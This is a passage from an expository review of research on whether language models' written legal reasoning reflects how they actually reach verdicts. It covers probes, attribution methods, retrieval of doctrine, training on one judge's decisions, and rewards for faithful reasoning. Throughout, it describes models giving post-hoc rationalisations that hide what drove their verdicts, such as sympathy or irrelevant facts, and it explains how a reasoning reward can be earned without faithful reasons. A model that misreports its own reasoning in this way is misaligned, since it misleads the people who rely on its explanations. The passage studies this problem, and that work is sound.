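The probes learned to predict the forced verdicts, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that either measures the model's real leaning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared the methods on general-knowledge questions with correct answers. When the two disagreed, the forced answer was more often right for DeepSeek-R1 early in its reasoning, but the probe was more often right for GPT-OSS.

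### Why measures of a sentence's importance disagreed

JeaniceK and colleagues also looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large effect on the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. Earlier research on mathematical reasoning had introduced the idea. They measured a sentence's importance in three ways:

- Resampling replaces the sentence with another that the model could have written, lets the model finish, and checks whether the verdict changes.
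- Masking deletes the sentence and measures how much the probabilities of the words in later sentences change.
- Attention analysis measures how much weight the model gives the sentence when it processes later ones.

Most of the anchors that resampling found were sentences recalling facts of the case, whereas in mathematics most had planned the next step or reconsidered an earlier one. But few sentences scored highly on more than one measure.

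This is partly because the measures capture different effects. In the Brooks case, deleting an early sentence about the 28-gram threshold markedly affected a sentence 16 places later. The two sentences shared much of their wording, so the deletion may just have left the model with less text to copy. A sentence can affect later wording like this without affecting the verdict. Attention went mostly to recent sentences, whether or not they mattered to the verdict, and its correlation with resampling importance was only 0.23.

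The researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but the 8-billion-parameter one for masking, and they compared most of the measures by eye. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the models.

Resampling is the most useful of the three for testing stated reasons, because it tests whether changing what the model wrote changes the verdict. A tester could apply it to the sentence in which a model adopts *Valle*. These cases, however, had no precedents to cite.

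### A correct verdict and another man's shovel

Legally irrelevant words can also contribute to a correct verdict. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual phrases in a case description contributed to the verdict. Two legal experts chose ten phrases from each case. The researchers masked these phrases in every possible combination, which gave 1,024 versions of the case, and recorded the model's log-odds for the words that state the verdict in each version.

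From these scores they calculated what each phrase contributed alone and what each combination added beyond its parts. In an invented example, the score for "assault" is 1 with both "chased" and "with an axe" masked, 2 with only "chased" visible, 3 with only "with an axe" visible, and 6 with both. The phrases add 1 and 2 separately, which would give a score of 4, so the combination adds another 2. The general formula for a set of phrases S is

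I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible. For the pair, this gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

This is an AND interaction, which has an effect only when all its phrases are visible, while an OR interaction has an effect when at least one is. The method divides the score between the two kinds to give the simplest explanation. The full set of interactions reproduces the model's score for all 1,024 versions. But different internal computations could produce the same scores, so the interactions are not necessarily the steps the model takes.

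Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases usually described someone else's conduct. The researchers counted an AND interaction as reliable if it included a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. They divided the effect of an OR interaction equally among its phrases and counted only the relevant phrases' share as reliable.

In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained for law, correctly gave "assault" as the verdict for Andy. "Slightly injured" raised the score for that verdict by 0.47 and "bit" raised it by 0.33, but "with a shovel", which describes Bob's action, raised it by 0.93. Reliable interactions accounted for only 41.5% of the total interaction strength.

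Four of the ten phrases were relevant, so a model that responded equally to all ten would have scored 40%. By this measure, SaulLM hardly distinguished Andy's conduct from the rest of the story.

The measure also ignores whether an effect raises or lowers the score. Bob's "death" phrase lowered the score for "assault" by 1.04, while "with a shovel" and "injuring" together raised it by 1.12. These two effects nearly cancelled out, but they still counted heavily against the model. Chen and colleagues found that more than 60% of the interaction strength cancelled out in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

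The study tested four models on five collections of cases, with 100 cases for each pairing of model and collection, and concluded that over half of the interactions, weighted by strength, were unreliable. In the individual cases it describes, that share ranged from about 13% to 70%.

The share of reliable interactions is also a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. In another case, two men robbed Andy at knifepoint. SaulLM's verdict was robbery when the description called Andy a judge, but "not mentioned" when it called him a volunteer. The shares of reliable interactions for the two versions were 81% and 84%. The changed verdict is much clearer evidence of a problem, because the victim's occupation has no bearing on whether the men committed robbery.

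Chen and colleagues also argue that the results challenge the view that these models can reason in long chains, because most of the interactions involved only a few phrases. But they calculate their score with the verdict as the model's immediate reply, without a chain of thought, so it cannot measure the effect of written reasoning. The models are also small and dated. SaulLM and the Chinese legal model BAI-Law were already included in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the audit.

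The experts chose unambiguous cases so that they could label each phrase as relevant or irrelevant. When precedent conflicts, some labels would depend on which rule is chosen. The hospital clerk's motive, curiosity, is relevant under the broad rule but not under the narrow one. The fact that she has three children is irrelevant under both, so an audit could measure its effect on the model.

### Legal factors in the hidden state

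The shovel case raises the question of whether models represent legally relevant facts or only the words that usually accompany them. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for 26 standard trade-secret factors in three small models: Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model write short passages and kept 6,992 that expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. A passage about missing security measures, for example, described a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls.

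Linear probes on hidden states detected every factor in all three models, with AUCs of at least 0.998. But a classifier given only the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect. The probes may therefore have detected wording such as "shared drive" rather than the legal fact that the company had failed to protect its secret. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and propose testing with passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

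They also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The best single feature for each factor averaged about 0.95, and five features together averaged nearly 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random ones. Much of the information was therefore in a few features.

In Qwen3 1.7B, the same feature was the best single indicator of both the factor that the secret could be reverse-engineered and the factor that the defendant had reverse-engineered it. A court needs to distinguish the two, because a defendant who could have worked out a secret honestly may still have stolen it.

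Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models use this information. Testing it would require suppressing or amplifying a feature and checking whether the output changes, which they leave to future work. Detecting a factor is only a first step towards distinguishing a precedent.

### Models trained on conflicting statements

When two sources conflict, a model may choose the more recent one, the one repeated more or less often, or the one in a particular position. In ordinary text these cues often favour the same answer, so the answer does not show which cue the model used. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small models on an artificial language to study this problem.

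Each document assigns values to items. In an invented equivalent, several statements that box 7 is red are followed by one that it is blue, some statements about other boxes, and then a question about the colour of box 7. The correct answer is always the latest value, here blue. In training, the latest value was also always the one stated least often, so "choose the most recent" and "choose the rarest" gave the same answer in every document. The researchers trained 75 models with 26 million parameters each, three for each of 25 settings, and all were at least 99.9% accurate.

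To separate the two rules, they edited new documents so that the older value appeared once and the latest value several times. In the example, the recency rule still favours blue, but the rarity rule now favours red. They then measured whether the edit raised the odds of red relative to blue. A model that relied only on recency should show no consistent shift in those odds.

The three models differed only in the random seed used for training, yet in one setting the odds moved towards the older value in 10% of documents for the first model, 48% for the second and 98% for the third. In 13 of the 25 settings, the gap between models was more than 30 percentage points. The training data did not favour either rule, so chance influenced which cues the models became sensitive to.

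Earlier in training, before the models learned to look up the item in the question, many of them copied whatever value was at a fixed distance from the end of the document. This gave the correct answer a third of the time when the correct value could be at any of three distances. When the researchers applied their test during this phase, 32 of the 75 models appeared to strongly prefer repeated values, although none of them could yet look up the right item. Such a test can therefore give a clear result even when the model is not yet making the choice being tested.

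These conflicts resemble an overruling more than a circuit split, because the latest statement is always correct, no matter how often the old one appears. The artificial statements also involve no courts, facts or arguments, and the models are thousands of times smaller than the models lawyers use.

The problem of overlapping cues applies to these cases too. *Valle* and *Royal Truck* adopted the narrow rule and are both more recent than *Rodriguez*, so a model that prefers the narrow rule may just be favoring recent decisions. Liao and Liang argue that the problem arises whenever cues coincide in training, regardless of model size, though they tested only one kind of small model. If they are right, an explanation of one model's choice may not hold for another model trained on the same data.

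### Limits of decoding and early answers

A probe can show that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. The hidden state very probably contains the fact that the clerk has three children, because the prompt mentions it. Detecting that fact with a probe would be no evidence that it affected the verdict.

The layer, or stage of computation, where a probe can first read a verdict is not necessarily where the model decides it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied models that grade other models' text, not legal cases. Editing the hidden state changed their verdicts at earlier layers than the first one where the verdict could be read.

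An early leaning is also weak evidence of rationalisation. The forecasting model's forced answer differed from its usual one on a third of questions, so its early answers were not always final. Even when the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have served as a check. Suppose a model leans towards acquitting the clerk and then works out whether *Rodriguez* binds the court. It finds that *Rodriguez* does not and acquits, but it might have convicted if it had found that it does. To test this, a researcher would have to change the result of the check and see whether the verdict changes.

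The cited authority may also have caused the early leaning, because a model processes the precedents in the prompt before it writes anything. Sadhu and colleagues began tracking the verdict only after the models had typically restated the authority. Taking the first measurement before the first written word would avoid this weakness, but it would not show whether the leaning came from the authority or the facts.

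### What an internal test of a split would have to show

If the clerk's case came before a court in a circuit that has not ruled, and the prompt contained both *Rodriguez* and *Valle*, a useful test would have to find a representation of the chosen rule that is distinct from the verdict. Because choosing the narrow rule in the clerk's case always means acquitting her, the tester would also need cases in which both rules give the same result, such as that of a hacker who is guilty under either. To show that the probe detects more than wording, it should outperform a classifier based on words alone and work on opinions about an unfamiliar statute.

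The tester would then edit the hidden state to favour the broad rule. The model should change its verdict on the clerk to guilty but still acquit a person who opened a permitted file for a permitted purpose. After an edit that favours the narrow rule, the model should still convict the hacker. If it acquits the hacker too, the tester has probably found a general leaning towards leniency rather than the choice of rule. Random edits of the same size should have little effect.

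Mentioning the clerk's children led the model to acquit her, but the swap tests didn't show how. An internal test could settle this too. The tester would keep the children in the facts but set the model's representation of the rule to what it was without them. If the model now convicts, sympathy changed the verdict by changing the choice of rule, and the citation to *Valle* was incomplete but described a real step. If it still acquits, sympathy affected the verdict in some other way, and the citation looks much more like post-hoc rationalisation.

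Edits like these require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot make them on closed models such as GPT-5. Results from a model with 8 billion parameters may also not hold for much larger ones.

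## Changing the instructions, the materials supplied and the training

Anyone can reword a model's instructions or add documents to its prompt, and a developer can retrain it, but most users lack the access needed to edit its hidden state. Rewording, adding documents and retraining can each alter which side the model takes, what it writes in support, or how closely the two are connected.

A model's decision can be easy to change. Models disregarded legal rules when Katz and Zamir told them to decide by justice, although GPT-4o resisted prompts about sympathy in the war crimes appeal. It is harder to tell whether a change has made the stated reasons more faithful, because the written opinion can improve without any change in how the model decides.

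### A template for legal reasoning

In an early method described in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) asked GPT-3 to decide criminal cases as legal syllogisms. They told it that the major premise is the law, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment, but gave it no examples.

In one case, A kicked B to the ground and took his phone by coercion. When told to think step by step, GPT-3 treated the kick and the taking as separate crimes and answered "theft and assault". When told to use a syllogism, it first wrote out the law of robbery and then correctly answered "robbery".

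On 800 Chinese cases, GPT-3 named the right charge 68.5% of the time when told to reason by syllogism, 64.5% with plain prompting and 58.8% when told to think step by step. The syllogism's four-point lead over plain prompting could be due to chance. Jiang and Yang also chose eight common charges on which GPT-3 already did fairly well. On a larger test set with over a hundred charges, plain prompting had scored only about 30%.

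The template makes the reasons tidier without making them faithful. In a theft case, GPT-3's step-by-step answer mentioned that the defendant had surrendered to the police and that the victim had forgiven him, and it listed "surrender" as a crime. The syllogism omitted both facts because the minor premise includes only facts that the major premise makes relevant. Jiang and Yang reasonably count this as an advantage. But if the surrender had affected the verdict, the template would have hidden its influence. If sympathetic facts about the hospital clerk led a model to acquit her, it could still complete the template correctly with the *Valle* rule, her permission to open the record and a verdict of not guilty.

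GPT-3's errors show that a model can reach a correct conclusion from a false premise. In one robbery case it cited Article 266 of China's Criminal Law instead of Article 263, the robbery provision, and still reached the right verdict. In a negligence case it invented a rule that negligently causing serious injury counts as intentional injury, and convicted the defendant of the wrong crime. Although that rule is legally wrong, it may well be an accurate account of how the model decided.

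### Supplying a court's doctrine

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested a similar idea on much stronger models than GPT-3, which is long obsolete. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, they asked whether having to reason in terms of established doctrine constrains a model that drafts decisions for a judge. Doctrine here means the tests and principles a court has developed through its decisions. It might constrain a model by directing its attention to relevant precedents or by imposing an order on its reasoning.

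The researchers used 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 11 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of assembly. Each model read a short summary that the Court's staff had written before the decision, then had to state whether the country had violated Article 11 and justify its answer in the Court's voice. In a sample summary, police used water cannon on demonstrators near the Iraqi border, and one of them broke her hip.

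The models decided each case with six different sets of materials:

- the case summary alone
- the summary and an outline of Article 11 doctrine, with 16 questions to consider
- the summary and passages from the Court's guide to Article 11, selected by their similarity to the case
- the summary and material selected by its place in the structure of the doctrine
- the summary and both kinds of selected material, in separate sections
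- the summary and a plan for the judgment, which GPT-5 had prepared from both kinds of material.

Selection by similarity works like a search engine. The software divided the guide into blocks of three paragraphs and ranked them twice by similarity to the case summary, once using keywords and once using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each ranking added 1/(60 + rank) to a block's score. A block that came first by keywords and tenth by meaning therefore scored 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.031, nearly twice the score of a block that came first in one ranking and was missing from the other. Another model then reordered the 30 highest-scoring blocks and kept up to 20.

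Selection by structure uses a map of the doctrine. The map links the stages of the Court's analysis, such as whether the state interfered with an assembly and whether the interference was justified, to the legal tests at each stage, and links those tests to questions, precedents and examples. For each case, a language model picked three to seven starting points on the map, and the software collected everything within five links of them. This method could give the model a precedent linked to the right test even if the precedent's facts and wording had little in common with the case.

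To prepare the plan, GPT-5 listed the legal questions in the case, attached precedents and quotations to each, and marked the points as critical, important or routine. It was instructed not to predict the outcome.

The table shows averages across seven set-ups: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 with low and high reasoning.

| Materials | Verdicts that matched the Court's | Score for the written answer (0 to 1) |
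|---|---|---|
| Case summary alone | 73% | 0.64 |
| Outline of doctrine | 75% | 0.64 |
| Similar passages | 80% | 0.68 |
| Material selected by structure | 87% | 0.71 |
| Both kinds, separately | 90% | 0.71 |
| Plan prepared by GPT-5 | 96% | 0.78 |

Telling the models to reason through the doctrine, without supplying any precedents, made no detectable difference. This may be because the sample summary already ends with the Court's questions to the parties, including whether there was interference and whether it was "prescribed by law and necessary". Even the models that received only the summary therefore had an outline of the doctrine. The models also had to give reasons in every version, so the experiment did not test how they answer when reasons aren't required.

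Engel and colleagues conclude that legislators could contain AI clerks by requiring them to justify decisions in doctrinal terms. But their results support supplying a model with the relevant doctrine much more strongly than merely requiring the model to use it.

With 13 cases, each case counts for about eight percentage points. The plan's 23-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 35 points. The averages combine opposite effects on different models. Similar passages raised GPT-4o from 10 correct verdicts to 13 but lowered GPT-5 with high reasoning from 11 to seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in all 13 cases without any help. The researchers registered four of the six versions in advance and added the outline and the plan later.

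Some models may also have been trained on the rulings. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have training data that end before the Court decided these cases, and both did at least as well with similar passages alone as with GPT-5's plan. Engel and colleagues point out that supplying doctrine should make no difference to a model that simply recalls the rulings.

That argument doesn't rule out leaks through the materials, however. GPT-5 wrote the plan, and its training data run to September 2024, so they may include some of the rulings. The Court's guide dates from 2025 and could mention some of the same cases, unless the researchers removed them. Either the plan or the guide could have led GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 to an outcome that was not in its own training data.

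### Better opinions and better verdicts

Most of the score for the written answer came from other language models, which rated each opinion on criteria such as depth of analysis and use of precedent. Supplying doctrine improved the citations most, partly because the plan listed precedents that "must appear in the judgment" and the raters rewarded precise references.

Engel and colleagues also report a composite score that combines the quality of the answer with the quality of the retrieved material. According to their description, the composite should equal the answer score when a model receives no retrieved material. In the published figures, it is only three-quarters of the answer score, as though retrieval had scored zero. GPT-4o with the summary alone, for example, has an answer score of 0.558 and a composite of 0.418. The composite therefore exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. Supplying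 similar passages raises the composite by 0.15 but the answer score by only 0.04.

An opinion with a composite score 0.1 higher was 4.3 percentage points more likely to reach the Court's result. But among opinions written with similar passages, higher scores went with a lower chance of doing so. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes up for weak reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models differed. With similar passages, Gemini 3 Pro and the two GPT-5 set-ups had the highest answer scores but matched the Court in only 46% to 62% of cases, while the other four had lower scores and matched it every time. The statistical model did not separate differences between models from differences between opinions. Either way, a well-written opinion was a poor guide to whether the verdict was right.

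The study's "faithfulness" score measures how well the retrieved text supports the claims in the opinion, so an opinion could score perfectly even if the model had decided the case on other grounds.

Only the materials changed between versions of the experiment, so they must have caused the average difference in verdicts. But the researchers never replaced correct doctrine with contrary doctrine, so the results don't show that a verdict depended on the authority the opinion cited.

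In two of the set-ups, the written reasons could not have affected the verdict. The prompt asked for the conclusion before the legal reasoning, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran without a separate thinking stage.

A stronger test would reverse two rules in the guide, which gives states little latitude when they ban assemblies in general and more when they punish disruption. If the verdicts changed accordingly, the models would be relying on the doctrine supplied. If the verdicts stayed the same, the models would be relying on something else, perhaps their memory of the real doctrine.

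The guide also presents one court's settled account of its own case law, so the experiment contained no conflict of precedent. In a circuit split, the retrieval software could supply the model with cases from only one side. The facts of the clerk's case resemble those of *Rodriguez*, in which an employee looked people up for personal reasons, so the software could return *Rodriguez* and leave out *Valle*. An open question would then look settled. A map of the doctrine would prevent this only if whoever built it had recorded the split.

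### Training on one judge's decisions

Training can give a model a preference that no instruction mentions. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) offers evidence that judges have such preferences, based on 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors for judges to consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not say how much weight each should have, which leaves judges about as much freedom as the law ever gives them.

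Zambrano used language models to extract the facts of each case and conventional statistical classifiers to predict the outcome. Some classifiers were trained on a single judge's rulings, and what they learned did not carry over to other judges. The best single-judge classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 92.85%. A general classifier trained on many judges' rulings reached 82.63%, though it had learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings.

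Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism, the view that outcomes depend on the judge as well as the law. The evidence is suggestive, but judges in different places also hear different cases. Courts in Agen placed 30% of the children with their fathers and courts in Pau placed 15%, and differences between local families may account for part of that gap. A judge who nearly always makes the same order is also easier to predict, whatever the reason.

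If judges do differ in this way, the choice of training data partly determines which side a model takes. A model trained only on the opinions of a judge who favoured the broad computer-fraud rule would probably favour it too, even in a circuit that was free to choose either rule. Training on many judges' opinions doesn't necessarily make a model neutral, because it may then learn the majority's preference.

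Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026), in *JudgeMeNot*, trained language models to write like particular judges. They converted individual judges' Hebrew decisions into training examples and compared the models' output with the judges' own text. Their method matched the judges' wording, style and meaning more closely than the alternatives did, and they report that the output was indistinguishable from human judges' reasoning.

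That tests imitation, and a perfect imitation would reproduce a judge's omissions. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's identity affected the judges' verdicts, but none of them gave it as a reason. A model trained on such decisions could learn from the outcomes to treat the two generals differently, and from the opinions not to mention the defendant's identity.

A tester could check for this by changing the judge's identity in the prompt while keeping the law and facts the same. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) describes versions of Google's Gemma 4 trained with and without the judge's identity in the prompt, and those trained with it would suit this test. If the verdict changes with the judge and both opinions cite only precedent, the opinions have left out something that affected the verdict.

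### Rewarding correct and informative reasoning

Developers can also train a model's reasoning directly. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese law in *LegalΔ*, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces several answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

They first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate 450 examples of legal reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The models then practised on 6,981 legal questions and wrote six answers to each. The reward for an answer was

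format + correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

The format term rewards the model for separating its reasoning from its answer. ΔQ is how much the reasoning raises the model's internal score for its answer, compared with giving that answer immediately. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the model gets 0.73 points when the reasoning raises the score by 5, 0.50 when it makes no difference, and 0.27 when it lowers the score by 5. If correctness is worth 0, the model gets no points for its reasoning.

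The full method raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average on five legal tasks from 63.5 to 73.5. Without the ΔQ term the average was 70.5, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. The term helped most in predicting criminal sentences, where accuracy rose from 56% to 67%.

The model can earn both parts of the reward without giving faithful reasons. Suppose the clerk's case is a training question, the answer key lists "not guilty", and sympathy for her children leads the model to acquit. The model writes an opinion that cites *Valle* and ends "she is therefore not guilty". It earns the correctness reward because its answer is correct. The opinion also makes the answer "not guilty" far more likely, if only because it states that conclusion, so ΔQ is high, and the model would earn nothing extra by mentioning the children.

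The ΔQ term compares the model's reasoning with no reasoning, but doesn't check whether different reasoning would change the answer. It also has the technical weakness of using raw scores instead of probabilities. If the reasoning raised the raw score of every possible word by 5, ΔQ would rise by 5 but the probability of every answer would stay the same.

Dai and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning to a separate, larger model, and the correct answers became more predictable to that model. This suggests the reasoning informs a reader, but the model that wrote it may still have decided on other grounds. When Sadhu and colleagues swapped the authority, the Legal-Δ model changed its verdict more often than other small models on only one of four tasks.

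An open split is another problem for this kind of training, because there is no correct answer to reward. A developer who marked the narrow rule as correct would teach the model to take that side.

### Planting a false argument in the model's reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) changed what a model appeared to have written, whereas the swap tests changed what it read. *RFEval* includes 1,082 multiple-choice questions on law.

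Han and colleagues first had each of 12 open-weight models answer a question normally. They then started the model again with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, written by OpenAI's o3, at the beginning of its reasoning, as if the model had written it. They used only the cases in which the planted argument contradicted the model's original position.

They counted a model as faithful on a question if it met two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to agree in both runs, unless it openly explained why it had changed course. The planted argument also had to change its later reasoning or its answer.

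The models were faithful on 70% of the legal questions, the highest rate among the seven kinds of task, compared with 28% for mathematics and 24% for programming. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as accepting the planted argument and then giving a different answer without comment. The rate on legal questions ranged from 40% for GPT-OSS 120B to 91% for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

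This is the most direct evidence that what a model writes about a legal question can influence its answer. But some of the 70% may reflect models that are easily led. Under the published definition, a model that openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer fails the second condition, because neither its position nor its answer has changed.

Han and colleagues suggest that models score well on law because it allows several defensible lines of argument, so a model can continue from a planted one without contradicting itself. Both sides of a circuit split are defensible, so a model could score well even if chance wording early in its reasoning had decided which rule it adopted.

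Han and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of two small models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B. The versions trained only to imitate worked examples were faithful about 60% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning lowered this to 46% for MiMo and 51% for Olmo. The researchers attribute the drop to rewards that score the format and the final answer but not whether the two are consistent. When they applied one such reward to the reasoning of four other models, inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63).

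Legal-Δ's training also combines imitation with reinforcement learning, so the result is a reason to be cautious about Legal-Δ. But the drop is an average over all seven tasks and may not apply to law. The MiMo version trained both ways scored only 7% on mathematics but 86% on the legal questions.

### Training for faithful reasons

Several recent methods put a test of faithfulness into the training itself. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step in the model's reasoning with a contrary statement and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

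log p(answer | question, original reasoning) − log p(answer | question, altered reasoning)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it doesn't fall, the step had no measurable influence. The method trains the model to raise these scores. Unlike Legal-Δ's reward, the score is based on comparing the reasoning with different reasoning.

*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) takes a similar approach. During training, the method corrupts a step in the model's reasoning, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus, and penalises the model if it still gives its original answer. The paper reports a much better balance between accuracy and faithfulness on arithmetic, logic, question answering and programming. However, its measure of faithfulness is very close to what the training rewards, so some of the improvement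 on that measure is expected. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also considers training promising, and aims to make the information behind an answer pass through the written reasoning instead of going directly from the prompt to the answer.

A legal version could change "*Rodriguez* binds this court" to "*Rodriguez* does not bind this court" and penalise a model that still convicts the clerk. But a court that is free to choose might adopt the broad rule because it finds *Rodriguez* persuasive, so an unchanged verdict would not always be a mistake. The penalty would also work badly on opinions that give two grounds, either of which is enough, because a model trained to change its answer whenever one ground fails would learn to ignore the other. The penalty is much safer in arithmetic, where a corrupted step usually should change the result.

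Another method changes the question instead of the reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when a separate "simulator" correctly predicts from its reasoning how it would answer altered versions of the question. In the clerk's case, a simulator that read an opinion based entirely on *Valle* would predict an acquittal whether or not the case mentioned her children. The model convicts when the sentence about them is missing, so the prediction would fail and the reward would be lower. For a higher reward, the model's reasoning would have to mention the children's influence, or its answer would have to stop depending on them.

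Hase and Potts report that their training worked better than prompting a model to be faithful, and that having a language model rewrite unfaithful reasoning was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. But training on cues that push a model towards an answer did not improve faithfulness about cues that push it away from one. When courts are split, a model might learn to report that a respected court's name moved it towards a rule, but still not report that another court's name moved it away from one.

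No one seems to have published a test of any of these methods on competing precedents. Anyone running such a test would also have to decide what counts as success. If a model disclosed that the clerk's children influenced its answer, its account would be more faithful but its legal opinion would be worse, because neither rule makes her family relevant.
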